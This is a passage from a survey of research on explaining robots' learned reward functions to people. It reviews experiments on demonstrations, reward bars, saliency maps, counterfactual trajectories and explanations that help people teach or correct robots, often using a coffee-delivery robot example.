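A deeper problem with grouping by reward is that it can combine routes that are bad for different reasons. The coffee robot's routes A, B and C have rewards of −7.1, −5.0 and −8.5. If they are equally likely, the best way to make two groups is to keep B separate and put A with C, which uses 0.92 bits and has a distortion of 0.33. The owner can then correctly predict that the robot will take route B, but can't tell that A is bad because it passes over the laptop and C is bad because it crowds the person. An owner who wants to correct the robot's weights needs to know that difference.

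The software used by Sanneman and colleagues also needs a complete list of items and their rewards, and it slows down considerably as the list grows. Dividing each of the coffee robot's six features into ten levels gives a million combinations. Doing the same with the 19 numbers that describe the arm and its surroundings gives 10¹⁹. Sanneman and colleagues expect approximate methods to help with larger problems, but a flat heat map could still show only two dimensions. If the reward function has six clearly named features, a list of six weights is also far shorter than a map of a million combinations. Automatic grouping may be most useful for rewards that nobody can write as a short formula.

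The method also needs the correct rewards to start from. This is less of an obstacle when explaining what a robot has learned, because the software can use the learned reward function, even if the robot has learned the wrong thing. A low distortion then means that the abstraction closely matches the robot's learned rewards, which may still differ from what its owner wants.

The effect of explanations on workload may be hard to detect in more realistic tasks. Merker and colleagues used a real robot arm and found no significant differences in workload whether or not the robot named the features it was uncertain about, with averages between 25.6 and 28.3. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) likewise reports no significant differences in cognitive load when people worked alongside a software agent with different kinds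 of explanation. Performance tended to be worse with combined explanations than with none, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). The paper suggests that explanations may interrupt teamwork without being especially hard to process.

These studies don't contradict the grid result, since neither varied the number of bits in an explanation. The participants with heat maps had no time limit and nothing else to attend to. But someone guiding an arm or keeping up with a teammate is already busy, so an extra bit may be a small part of what they have to process.

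### Fitting the detail to the person

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) examines which details to remove from an explanation. The study taught 99 people rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. One rule was that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. Some explanations merged details, for instance by writing "water or mud" instead of saying which one the flower grew in. Others left out details that made no difference in the examples, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. For each kind of organism, participants studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations.

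People whose explanations merged details classified more plants correctly than people who saw the full explanations. Those whose explanations both merged and omitted details were also faster than people who saw the full explanations or only merged details. This suggests that merging helped understanding and omission saved time. The overall test for accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the group with omission alone had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit for them. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

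The experiment was about classification rules, but its two kinds of simplification resemble a reward abstraction and a feature subset. However, they preserved the correct answer for every example in the set, which a reward abstraction or feature subset may not do. Omitting spiky leaves from a rule is safe only until someone finds a flower without them. Similarly, the coffee robot's designer could safely leave out height if every route ran at the same height, but not after someone put a shelf over the table.

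Other researchers have tried to account for what the listener takes in. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) divides the information a user retains by the information in the explanation. Someone who retains one of the two bits about the four squares would score 0.5. The paper's formula for cognitive load is a weighted sum of an explanation's duration and complexity. By this formula, a heat map that people read at a glance could have a lower load than a spoken list with the same number of bits. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly subtracts the effort of producing and processing a message from its usefulness, and lets that effort depend on obscurity as well as length.

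A robot could also adjust its explanations as it gives them. In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (2025), a small humanoid robot called NAO gives people spoken instructions for tasks on a touchscreen. It monitors their attention and understanding, which a computer model uses to choose how to help them. The instructions concern the person's task rather than the robot's reward function, but a robot could in principle use the same signals to set β. The coffee robot might show two groups of features to a distracted owner and the weights of all six features once the owner has time to look.

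Someone would still have to decide how much detail each person gets. Sanneman and colleagues warn that this person may be an engineer or designer whose priorities differ from the user's, and who might choose thorough explanations that users find too hard.

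## Experiments on demonstrations, behaviour summaries and reward decomposition

Machine teaching chooses demonstrations with a model of how people learn, and several experiments have tested such models on real viewers.

### Demonstrations for an imperfect viewer

In 2017, Huang and colleagues taught people the reward function of a simulated self-driving car that shared a three-lane road with one other car. The reward function's five features were closeness to the other car, acceleration, changes of speed, turning and distance from the goal. Software could choose examples from 21,216 traffic situations. The informative situations forced the car to choose between two strategies, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it.

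The software chose examples for one exact viewer and five approximate ones. Approximate viewers tolerate some distance d between the trajectory shown and the one a candidate set of weights would produce. Some reject a candidate only if d exceeds a limit, while others multiply its plausibility by e^(−λd). The distance was measured by reward, by position on the road or by strategy. Three measures and two rules gave five approximate viewers rather than six because the two rules give the same result when d depends only on strategy.

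The software picked only one example for the exact viewer, because every wrong candidate would have made the car drive at least slightly differently in that situation. The approximate viewers needed more examples, up to eight.

The study recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could name the car's two possible goals afterwards. Each person watched the examples chosen for one model of the viewer. In each of six new situations, they then saw four trajectories, picked the one that matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer added the confidence rating to their score, and a wrong answer subtracted it.

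People learned little more from most of the approximate models than from the exact one, even though the approximate models showed them more examples. The best approximate model, which kept every candidate whose trajectory stayed close to the real one on the road, beat the exact model (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues used the same data to pick it as the best of five. A simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.125, so this is weak evidence that modelling human error helps.

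They also tested whether choosing the examples helped. Another 28 people saw eight random situations, much as a passenger would on ordinary trips. People shown examples chosen with the best approximate model scored higher than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for a viewer who makes exact inferences seemed to work less well than the random situations.

### Seeing only one side of a choice

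None of the models had predicted the pattern in people's answers. People did well on strategies they had seen, but if they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had watched the car merge in front of another car tended to think it always would, even where the same weights would make it brake and merge behind.

The coffee robot could mislead its owner in the same way. When a vase blocks route B, the robot carries the cup over the laptop to avoid crowding the person. A clip of this is very informative to someone who reasons about the reward weights, but an owner who sees nothing else may conclude that the robot prefers to pass above laptops.

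Huang and colleagues therefore had the software add examples until every strategy had appeared at least once. In a follow-up with 53 people, the best approximate model with these additions beat the random situations (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is barely significant, and Huang and colleagues note that they did not correct it for multiple comparisons. They also report p = 0.07 for the overall effect of coverage, but their test statistic (F = 1.82) implies about 0.18.

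Probably the most useful finding is that people seem to copy the behaviour they have seen as well as infer the reasons for it. A good set of demonstrations therefore has to include situations where the robot stops behaving in its usual way.

### Anticipating what the viewer expects

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* approaches the same problem from the viewer's side. A demonstration teaches most when the robot does something the viewer didn't expect, so the software tries to work out what the viewer expects. It proceeds as follows:

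1. It starts with all the weights the viewer might believe in, perhaps assuming only that every action has a cost.
2. It draws a sample of these weights.
3. For each possible demonstration and each sampled set of weights, it finds the route that a viewer with that belief would expect.
4. It compares the expected route with the robot's real one. If μ stands for the feature totals along a route, the real weights w must satisfy w·(μ_real − μ_expected) ≥ 0.
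5. It picks the demonstration whose inequalities rule out the largest share of the remaining weights.
6. It removes those weights and returns to step 2, until no demonstration would rule out any more.

In the delivery world, where every action carries a penalty of 1, a two-action detour shows the viewer that the penalty for mud is at least 2. The viewer might then expect the robot to always avoid mud, even if that means a four-action detour around a wider patch. The software therefore shows the robot walking straight through the wider patch, showing that the penalty for mud is at most 4.

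An earlier method generates alternatives by changing one action in the robot's route and then taking the best route from there. This can produce a route that first avoids the mud and then goes through it. No set of weights would explain such a route, so a viewer is unlikely to have expected it.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons compared the two methods in a study with 216 people and analysed data from 212 of them. They also tested whether it helps to introduce features gradually, such as teaching the penalty for mud before the value of a battery. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid worlds, then drew the robot's best route in six new situations per world. The software had sorted these tests by difficulty, based on how many of a viewer's likely beliefs would lead to the right answer. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard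 ones, so the sorting predicted difficulty well.

| Choice of demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes, all features at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action changes, features added gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's expectations, all features at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expectations, features added gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

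Averaged over both ways of introducing features, the new method did better than the old one on hard tests (44% against 37%) and worse on easy ones (83% against 90%). Both differences were significant, but the overall difference was not. A study with tests of only one difficulty would therefore have favoured one of the methods.

In the table, the loss on easy tests comes entirely from the group that saw all features at once. In two of the three worlds, the software gave this group less informative demonstrations than it could have, so that every group would see the same number of demonstrations. The loss may therefore have more to do with this adjustment, or with the abrupt start, than with the idea of anticipating expectations.

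Participants also reported more mental effort with the new method's surprising demonstrations, and replayed them slightly more often. The group that scored best on hard tests gave a median effort rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 in each of the other groups.

### Checking what the viewer has learned

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, had the software test people during the lesson, because even a good prediction of what viewers will learn is wrong for some of them. Lee later compared this lesson with a bare list of weights.

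The software represents a viewer's possible beliefs as a cloud of points, each representing one set of weights. After a demonstration, points that agree with it stay equally plausible, while those that contradict it become exponentially less plausible the further they are from agreeing. After a wrong test answer, the software also updates the cloud, then shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests the viewer again. If they fail again, it continues with tests and feedback until they succeed.

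The study randomly assigned people to three versions of the lesson, with 68 people in each after exclusions. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took a test after each part of the lesson and saw the correct answer if they were wrong. The third received the full version, including extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all three groups.

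Average regret was 0.42 for demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and 0.24 with the full treatment. Only the difference between demonstrations alone and the full treatment was significant. Most of that difference came from the harder skateboard world, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. As in Lee's later comparison, some of the improvement may come from practice at drawing routes.

Participants didn't notice the improvement, and rated their own understanding about the same in all three groups. In the skateboard world, people who took tests without further help found the lesson harder to use than people who saw only demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), and several of them asked for more demonstrations. Showing people that they are wrong without helping them further may mostly frustrate them.

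In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve these tests with two ideas from mathematics teaching. One group had to explain each answer in writing. Another saw a robot take a wrong route and had to explain and correct the error. The wrong routes came from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, so they targeted real misunderstandings. A control group only predicted routes.

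Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned about a day later for a second test. Narayan found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, regret or reported effort. Both groups that wrote explanations gave more correct answers on the second test than on the first, while the control group gave fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59). With only 8 to 12 people per group on the second test, the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

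### Reward bars and saliency maps

Reward decomposition reduces guesswork by showing why the robot preferred an action. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 124 people with no training in AI, most of them students. Participants watched a program control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the program had to choose an object on the map to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side took damage.

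The study compared reward bars with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a scene that most affect a program's calculations. To make the maps, the software changed one property of an object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and recorded how much the expected reward changed. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each decision, participants predicted the program's choice, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation if it had one. At the end, they described in writing how the program made decisions.

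Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions on whether they showed an understanding of four ideas, such as that the program tries to maximise its score. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, where 100 points was full credit for the basic ideas.

With the groups pooled, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). However, both comparisons include the group that saw everything, so they don't show that either explanation works well alone.

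The bars also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the program's behaviour. The program predicted heavy penalties for hurting its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its predictions still reflected those accidents. Eight participants noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars. This is a strong argument for using decomposition to inspect a program, although most people who saw the bars missed the fault.

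People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported more mental demand on a 21-point version of the NASA-TLX workload scale than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007), a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. The group with both explanations also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps combined would predict. This group had up to four rows of saliency maps, against one row for the group with maps alone, so the extra pressure may come from the additional maps as much as from combining two kinds of explanation.

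Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate group and the control group was the most accurate. In one of these, a control participant correctly guessed that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine several factors and guessed wrong. No group clearly improved over the session.

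Reward bars did help when the program's priorities differed from common sense. The program ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, but many participants expected it to defend a friendly city from an enemy tank. None of its six reward components was about tanks. The two groups with reward bars made the most accurate predictions for all three decisions involving a tank, though for two of these no group got more than a quarter of its predictions right.

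Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the control group already predicted the right action, so an explanation could only have distracted those participants. But people who are confident in a wrong prediction may not ask for an explanation. Participants who expected the program to defend the city would have had no reason to ask until they saw it do something else.

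### Reward bars with behaviour summaries

Septon and colleagues tested their combination of reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS in an experiment with four groups. Each group saw moments either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or drawn at random from the program's behaviour, with or without reward bars. Only the groups without bars saw videos.

One study used a simulated car on a highway and the other used Pac-Man. The analysis included 127 online participants in the first and 159 in the second. Each study used several programs with different priorities. One driving program, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the program prioritised, or that it gave both equal priority.

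Reward bars led to more correct answers in both studies. The effect was clearer in Pac-Man (p < 0.001 for every comparison of a group with bars to one without). HIGHLIGHTS alone worked better than showing random moments in Pac-Man but not on the highway, where the car could do little that looked distinctive. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

The combination looked more promising where a program's priorities were close. The table shows how often people got two of the hardest comparisons right.

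| What people saw | Driver prefers speed to lane changes | Pac-Man prefers ghosts to ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, blind guessing would be right a third of the time. No group did better than that for the ghost-hunting Pac-Man, and people who watched videos of the driver did worse. The videos probably misled them about what the driver was rewarded for.

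The Pac-Man test also favoured the bars. Septon and colleagues decided what each program preferred by watching its actions and Q-values over several games. The bars display Q-values, so people who saw them had some of the information used to set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition may have suited the task too well.

The test measured whether participants could tell what a program preferred in practice, which is not quite its reward function either. One program mostly ate ordinary pills, although a ghost earned it far more points, and the correct answer was that it preferred pills. A participant who had learned the exact points and answered accordingly would have lost marks. The bars convey well what a program is pursuing, which is what a bystander needs to know, but an owner who wants to correct the points needs to know the points themselves.

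As in the lesson experiments, people's opinions were a poor guide to their understanding. In the highway experiment, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos were about as satisfied as people who saw bars, though they gave fewer correct answers.

### Reward functions without named features

Each of these techniques needs features that a person can name, such as mud, speed or ghosts. A reward function inside a neural network may have no such features, but it can still score any behaviour. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) use those scores to explain the reward function. They show a short piece of the robot's behaviour beside an alternative that starts from the same state, and give the average reward for each. If a car scores 4 for driving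 straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

The scores add a lot of information. When the vase blocks route B, the coffee robot's choice of A over C shows only that the person's penalty is at least as large as the laptop's. With total rewards of −7.1 and −8.5 on the screen, the viewer also knows that the difference is 1.4. The two routes differ by 0.7 in closeness to the person and by 0.7 in closeness to the laptop, so:

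0.7 × (p(person) − p(laptop)) = 1.4

The person's penalty is therefore exactly 2 larger. This calculation still requires knowing the features and their amounts, which a viewer of a neural reward function would have to guess.

There are almost endless possible alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria and combine the scores in a weighted sum. The two rewards should differ a lot, but the two pieces of behaviour should be similar and short. They should start when the robot's policy strongly favours some actions. The alternative should be something a robot with this reward function could plausibly do, and each new pair should differ from earlier ones.

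The more thorough of their two search methods treats every state in a recorded trajectory as a possible starting point and builds a tree of alternative actions from it. It tries a branch, continues with random actions until the attempt ends, and scores the resulting pair. It uses these scores to choose which branches to explore further and which action to take next. The quicker method departs from the recorded behaviour three times and then follows the robot's usual policy. The thorough search took about 15 seconds per explanation and the quicker one about five.

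Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a small simulated burning building, where a player rescues people and fights the fire. They used a neural network instead of human viewers and trained it on 800 pairs and their rewards. The network then predicted the rewards of behaviour it hadn't seen, and they measured success by the correlation between its predictions and the real rewards.

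The network learned most from the thorough search, somewhat less from the quick one and much less from random alternatives. But the correlation between its predictions and the reward was no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including too few examples and a reward function that often gave different scores to apparently similar situations.

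### What a simulated learner can establish

A simulated learner can show that an explanation contains usable information. If the network had learned nothing from 800 pairs, there would be little reason to show them to people. A simulated learner also allows comparisons too large to run with human participants. Wehner and colleagues compared 30 ways of weighting their six criteria and generated 1,000 explanations for each. The ranking of the three search methods is reasonably convincing for the same reward function and network.

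A person might not learn as much as the network did. Viewing 800 pairs at ten seconds per pair would take more than two hours. The network also received 46 hand-made features of each piece of behaviour, such as the average distance from an object, although the technique is meant for reward functions without named features. A human viewer would have to notice what mattered in the pictures. But people know what a fire is and why someone would run from it, so they could also score higher than the network.

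Testing with a simulated learner can also lead researchers to choose the wrong design. Keeping the pairs short hardly helped the network, which can handle dozens of features at once. Wehner and colleagues warn against concluding that people don't need short explanations, since people can draw inferences about only a few features at a time. Tests on a network also can't measure workload, such as how tiring people find an explanation.

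Huang and colleagues tested the same examples on simulated viewers and real people. Examples chosen for viewers who judge by position on the road worked well for many other kinds of simulated viewer and, as this suggested, also did best with real people. But random situations taught the approximate simulated viewers very little, whereas the best selected examples had no significant advantage over random situations with real people. No simulated viewer showed the human tendency to assume that the car always uses the one strategy it has demonstrated.

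Sets of demonstrations that are equally informative in theory can also differ in how well they teach people. In the experiment by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, all four sets of demonstrations left an ideal learner with the same range of possible weights. Human viewers scored from 75% to 91% on the easy tests, depending on which set they saw.

Part of the problem is that people learn in different ways, so no single simulated learner can represent them all. Narayan had coders sort 363 written explanations by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, as these models assume. Two mostly imitated earlier demonstrations, four restated the task, three wrote mainly about how confused or confident they were, and one fitted none of these groups. The people who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot best. A simulated viewer that infers reward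 weights is therefore a fair model of the people who need the least help, and software that relies on it may choose poor demonstrations for everyone else.

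## Experiments in which the person then teaches or corrects

A person who can correctly rank the features in a robot's reward function may still not know what to show the robot next. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by what people do afterwards, such as whether they give the robot better examples or stop teaching at the right time.

### When the person is missing part of the reward

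In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) reversed the usual problem by studying a robot that knows the reward function of a shared task and a human partner who may not. Their method assumes that people who play badly are reasoning well from an incomplete reward function. Suppose one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another 100. Someone who walks towards the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100.

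The software splits the reward function into n components and works out the best behaviour under each of the 2ⁿ subsets of them. It finds the subset that best fits what the person has done. It then adds each missing component in turn, simulates the rest of the task, and picks the component that would raise the person's total reward the most. The robot's message names the person's planned action, the failure it would lead to, and the reason.

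Twenty-six people tried this in a game of colour Sudoku with an industrial robot arm called Sawyer. The person and the robot each filled the three rows nearest them on a six-by-six board with coloured blocks. No row could repeat a colour, and no two touching squares could share one, even diagonally. Participants had to do a multiplication problem before placing each block, which gave the robot time to interrupt. If they chose a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot told them so. For one of the two groups, it also said which rule the block would break.

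Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning placed a fatal block anyway, compared with two of the ten who heard the reason. Tabrez and colleagues hadn't expected this difference and reported no significance test for it, but Fisher's exact test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.02.

The explanation seems to have given these participants a reason to take the warning seriously. It probably didn't teach them a missing part of the reward function, because the researchers had already taught them both rules and checked that they understood. One participant who ignored a warning that came without an explanation wrote that it "did not give details regarding the wrong step". Two people failed despite the explanation. One had been too absorbed to take in what the robot was saying, and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor.

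The method can find only rewards that the player is missing. If a player imagined a bonus for symmetrical patterns, the robot could not correct them. The method also becomes impractical for long reward functions, since each extra component doubles the number of versions.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that when a robot asks a person which of two trajectories they prefer, the person also infers from the question what the robot has learned. Suppose a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low route that stacks the dishes with a high route that doesn't. The person sees both features vary and wrongly concludes that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

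To avoid this, the software models what people infer from questions. It describes the robot's learning by the behaviour the robot would choose now, using the average of each feature (μ) and its standard deviation (σ), which is large if the robot is uncertain. The dish robot might have an average of 0 for distance from the stack and 0.5 for height, with standard deviations of 0 and 0.3. The model assumes that people expect questions to resemble this behaviour:

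P(Q | μ, σ) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features in question Q. If both routes stack the dishes and their heights are 0.2 and 0.8, the question exactly matches what the robot has learned and the exponential is 1. If the high route also leaves the dishes at a distance of 1 from the stack, the average and standard deviation of that distance both rise to 0.5. The exponential falls to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so the question reflects the robot's knowledge less accurately.

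A question can show a person exactly what the robot has learned without helping the robot learn more. For example, the robot might ask the person to choose between a route that starts low and ends high and one that starts high and ends low. The person can see that the robot is still unsure about height, but both routes have the same average height, so neither answer helps. Habibian and colleagues therefore score each question by the information the robot expects to gain plus a weighted measure of how well the person would understand what it has learned. As the robot learns, each answer adds less information, so the questions gradually shift toward showing the person what the robot has learned.

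In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned. They correctly rated the robot as less certain about the features it hadn't learned (p < 0.001). Another 50 people understood questions that varied two uncertain features at once about as well as questions that varied them separately. But there were only three features, and Habibian and colleagues expect combined questions to become confusing when there are more.

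A study with ten people then used a real robot arm to compare the combined method with one that chose questions only to gain information. The robot's final behaviour matched participants' wishes about equally well with both methods, but participants found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing.

A second study, with ten new people, tested whether this helped them make decisions. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 purely informative questions, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any part of the task, even the parts it had learned. With the combined questions, they recognised that it knew which shelf to use and where on it to put the cup, but not which cup to take.

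In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants given purely informative questions never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12, while with the combined questions they stopped after about six. A test of reward understanding would not have measured this difference. But the robot in this task did learn, so the result doesn't show whether people would have kept teaching a robot that hadn't yet learned. The cup result suggests that they might have noticed it hadn't.

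### Approving or rejecting the robot's reasons

A person can also correct the explanation itself. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who always stop for people walking dogs. The training data contain no dogs on their own, so a reward function that favors stopping only when a person and a dog are together fits the data as well as one that favors stopping for either.

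A tester picks a familiar scene, such as a person with two dogs, and asks the software to explain the scene's reward. The software gives the reward and a number for how much each feature affects it. If the number for dogs is low, the tester can foresee that a car using this reward function may not stop for a stray dog, even though nobody has tested that situation. The tester then rejects the explanation, and the software offers another from a different reward function that also fits the data. The tester picks whichever explanation is closer to the right reasoning. The software rules out reward functions that conflict with this choice, and the process repeats until the tester accepts the explanations.

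The numbers can come from the *gradient*, which is how fast the reward changes as each feature increases. In a linear reward function, the gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who could write out the correct explanation would reveal the whole reward function at once. Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. If the explanations were random, each choice would halve the range of possible weights on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99% of it. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random.

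The other main option they tested was a saliency map, which they define as the size of each gradient without its sign. With six features, even a perfect map leaves up to 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs.

The tests used a simulated tester instead of people. In five simulated worlds, it chose between 64 pairs of explanations for linear reward functions and 256 pairs for neural networks. The table shows the average rewards in two of the worlds.

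| Feedback | Dog-walking world | Lava world |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.19 | −7.72 |
| Choices between saliency maps | −15.6 | −5.50 |
| Choices between gradients | −2.01 | −2.50 |
| Best possible reward | −2.00 | −2.50 |

With dogs, feedback on saliency maps was far worse than no feedback. The maps identified dogs as important but couldn't show whether the car should gain or lose reward by stopping for them. A feature-ranking test would miss this problem because it also ignores whether a feature's effect is positive or negative. The problem becomes serious once someone uses the explanation to correct the robot.

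The simulated tester never made a mistake. A human tester would have to judge weights directly, which may be hard for people who, like Lee's participants, struggle to predict behaviour from weights. *Tell me why* (2024) objects that the method works only where people understand the features, and that it learns from a fixed collection of past behaviour instead of while the robot is acting.

### Telling people the weights or the uncertainty

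A list of weights shows the robot's best current estimate but not how confident the robot is in it. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot wants a penalty of 6 for closeness to the laptop. The table shows what the owner would learn from a list of weights and from a message that names only the uncertain features.

| Robot's estimate of the penalty | List of weights | Message about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
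| 0, confident | 0 | No mention of the laptop |
| 0, uncertain | 0 | Names the laptop |
| 6, uncertain | 6 | Names the laptop |
| 6, confident | 6 | No mention of the laptop |

The list shows the owner that a penalty of 0 is wrong, but not whether one more demonstration would fix it. They may also stop teaching when they see a 6, even if the estimate is so uncertain that a few careless demonstrations could change it. The message tells them where more teaching would help, but they miss the confident error in the first row.

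The message is much easier to use because it gives the owner one feature to think about. To find an error in the list, the owner has to compare every weight with their own wishes, which they may never have put into numbers. None of the studies with people described here compared the two, so it is unclear which leads to better teaching.

### Finding and naming the neglected feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues tested a message about uncertainty on a real robot arm. Their software finds neglected features by looking for ones that vary a lot between demonstrations.

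How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the software first simulates people who attend to each possible combination of features. It records how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't, then compares the real demonstrations with these records. Suppose the variation in laptop distance is six times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they attended to it, and the variation in tilt is five times as likely if they attended to the tilt as if they ignored it. If all combinations were equally likely beforehand, the person would be six times as likely to have ignored only the laptop as to have ignored nothing, and 30 times as likely to have ignored only the laptop as to have ignored only the tilt.

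People also ignore features that don't matter, such as the distance from an apple. To avoid pointless requests, a language model keeps only the features on the list that a typical person would consider necessary for the task.

The robot then puts the name of the neglected feature into a fixed sentence that asks for demonstrations focused on it. The software then assumes that the person paid little attention to the laptop and a lot to everything else in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. Without this distinction, it might treat a tilted cup in the new demonstrations as evidence that the person doesn't mind spills.

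Twelve people taught a Franka robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each received three kinds of request. In the *unguided* condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the *rollout* condition, it first performed the route it had learned. In the *explanation* condition, an experimenter read aloud the sentence naming the neglected feature. Before each condition, the researchers reminded participants of all four goals: to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics, and away from people.

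Participants gave three new demonstrations for each of two tasks. The earlier demonstrations had neglected the distance from the person in one task and from the laptop in the other. The software learned a reward function from the earlier and new demonstrations together. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the routes the software selected, as a fraction of the gap between the worst and best available routes.

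| Result | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the advantage was only about 4% of the gap. Without the explanation, extra teaching made the reward function slightly worse. Watching the robot's route didn't help, and participants often misjudged which feature the robot had failed to learn. This fits the earlier experiments in which people struggled to infer reward weights from behaviour.

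### What the explanation changed

The explanation could have helped by improving the demonstrations or by letting the software make better use of them. To separate these effects, Merker and colleagues repeated the learning with different assumptions about what people attended to. When the software assumed that people attended equally to all features, the demonstrations from the explanation condition changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as unguided teaching. When it assumed that people in all three conditions attended to the neglected feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant, although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

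Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the software's assumption about what people were attending to. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies this assumption, because a person without one may be focusing on anything. The argument is reasonable, but adding the explanation to a robot's interface probably won't help much unless designers also change how its software learns.

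The explanation changed how people taught. When it named the distance from the person, participants' average distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as in the unguided condition, which suggests that some participants stopped paying attention to the laptop. This would be harmful if the software treated all demonstrations alike.

More surprisingly, participants also differed more on the feature the explanation named. When it named the laptop, the standard deviation of participants' average distances from the laptop rose from 0.062 to 0.137, but the overall average barely changed. Some people took the explanation as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and moved the arm closer, while others kept it as far away as they could. The explanation didn't specify whether the robot was too close or too cautious, which a weight or a picture might have made clear. The researchers'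 reward function gave higher scores for extra distance, so participants who demonstrated a sensible working distance scored lower.

The differences in workload were not significant (p = 0.48). Merker and colleagues had expected the explanation to reduce workload by giving people less to think about, but everyone still had to guide the same robot arm through the same kind of movement. Everyone also gave the same number of demonstrations, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanation would let people finish teaching sooner.

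People who preferred the rollout liked having a specific route to fix, while those who preferred the explanation liked being told where to direct their effort. One person who preferred unguided teaching said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to correct it.

### Comparing routes instead of demonstrating them

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, their follow-up from October 2026, Merker and colleagues argue that asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to show the neglected feature. In their new method, the robot produces pairs of routes and the person only has to choose between them.

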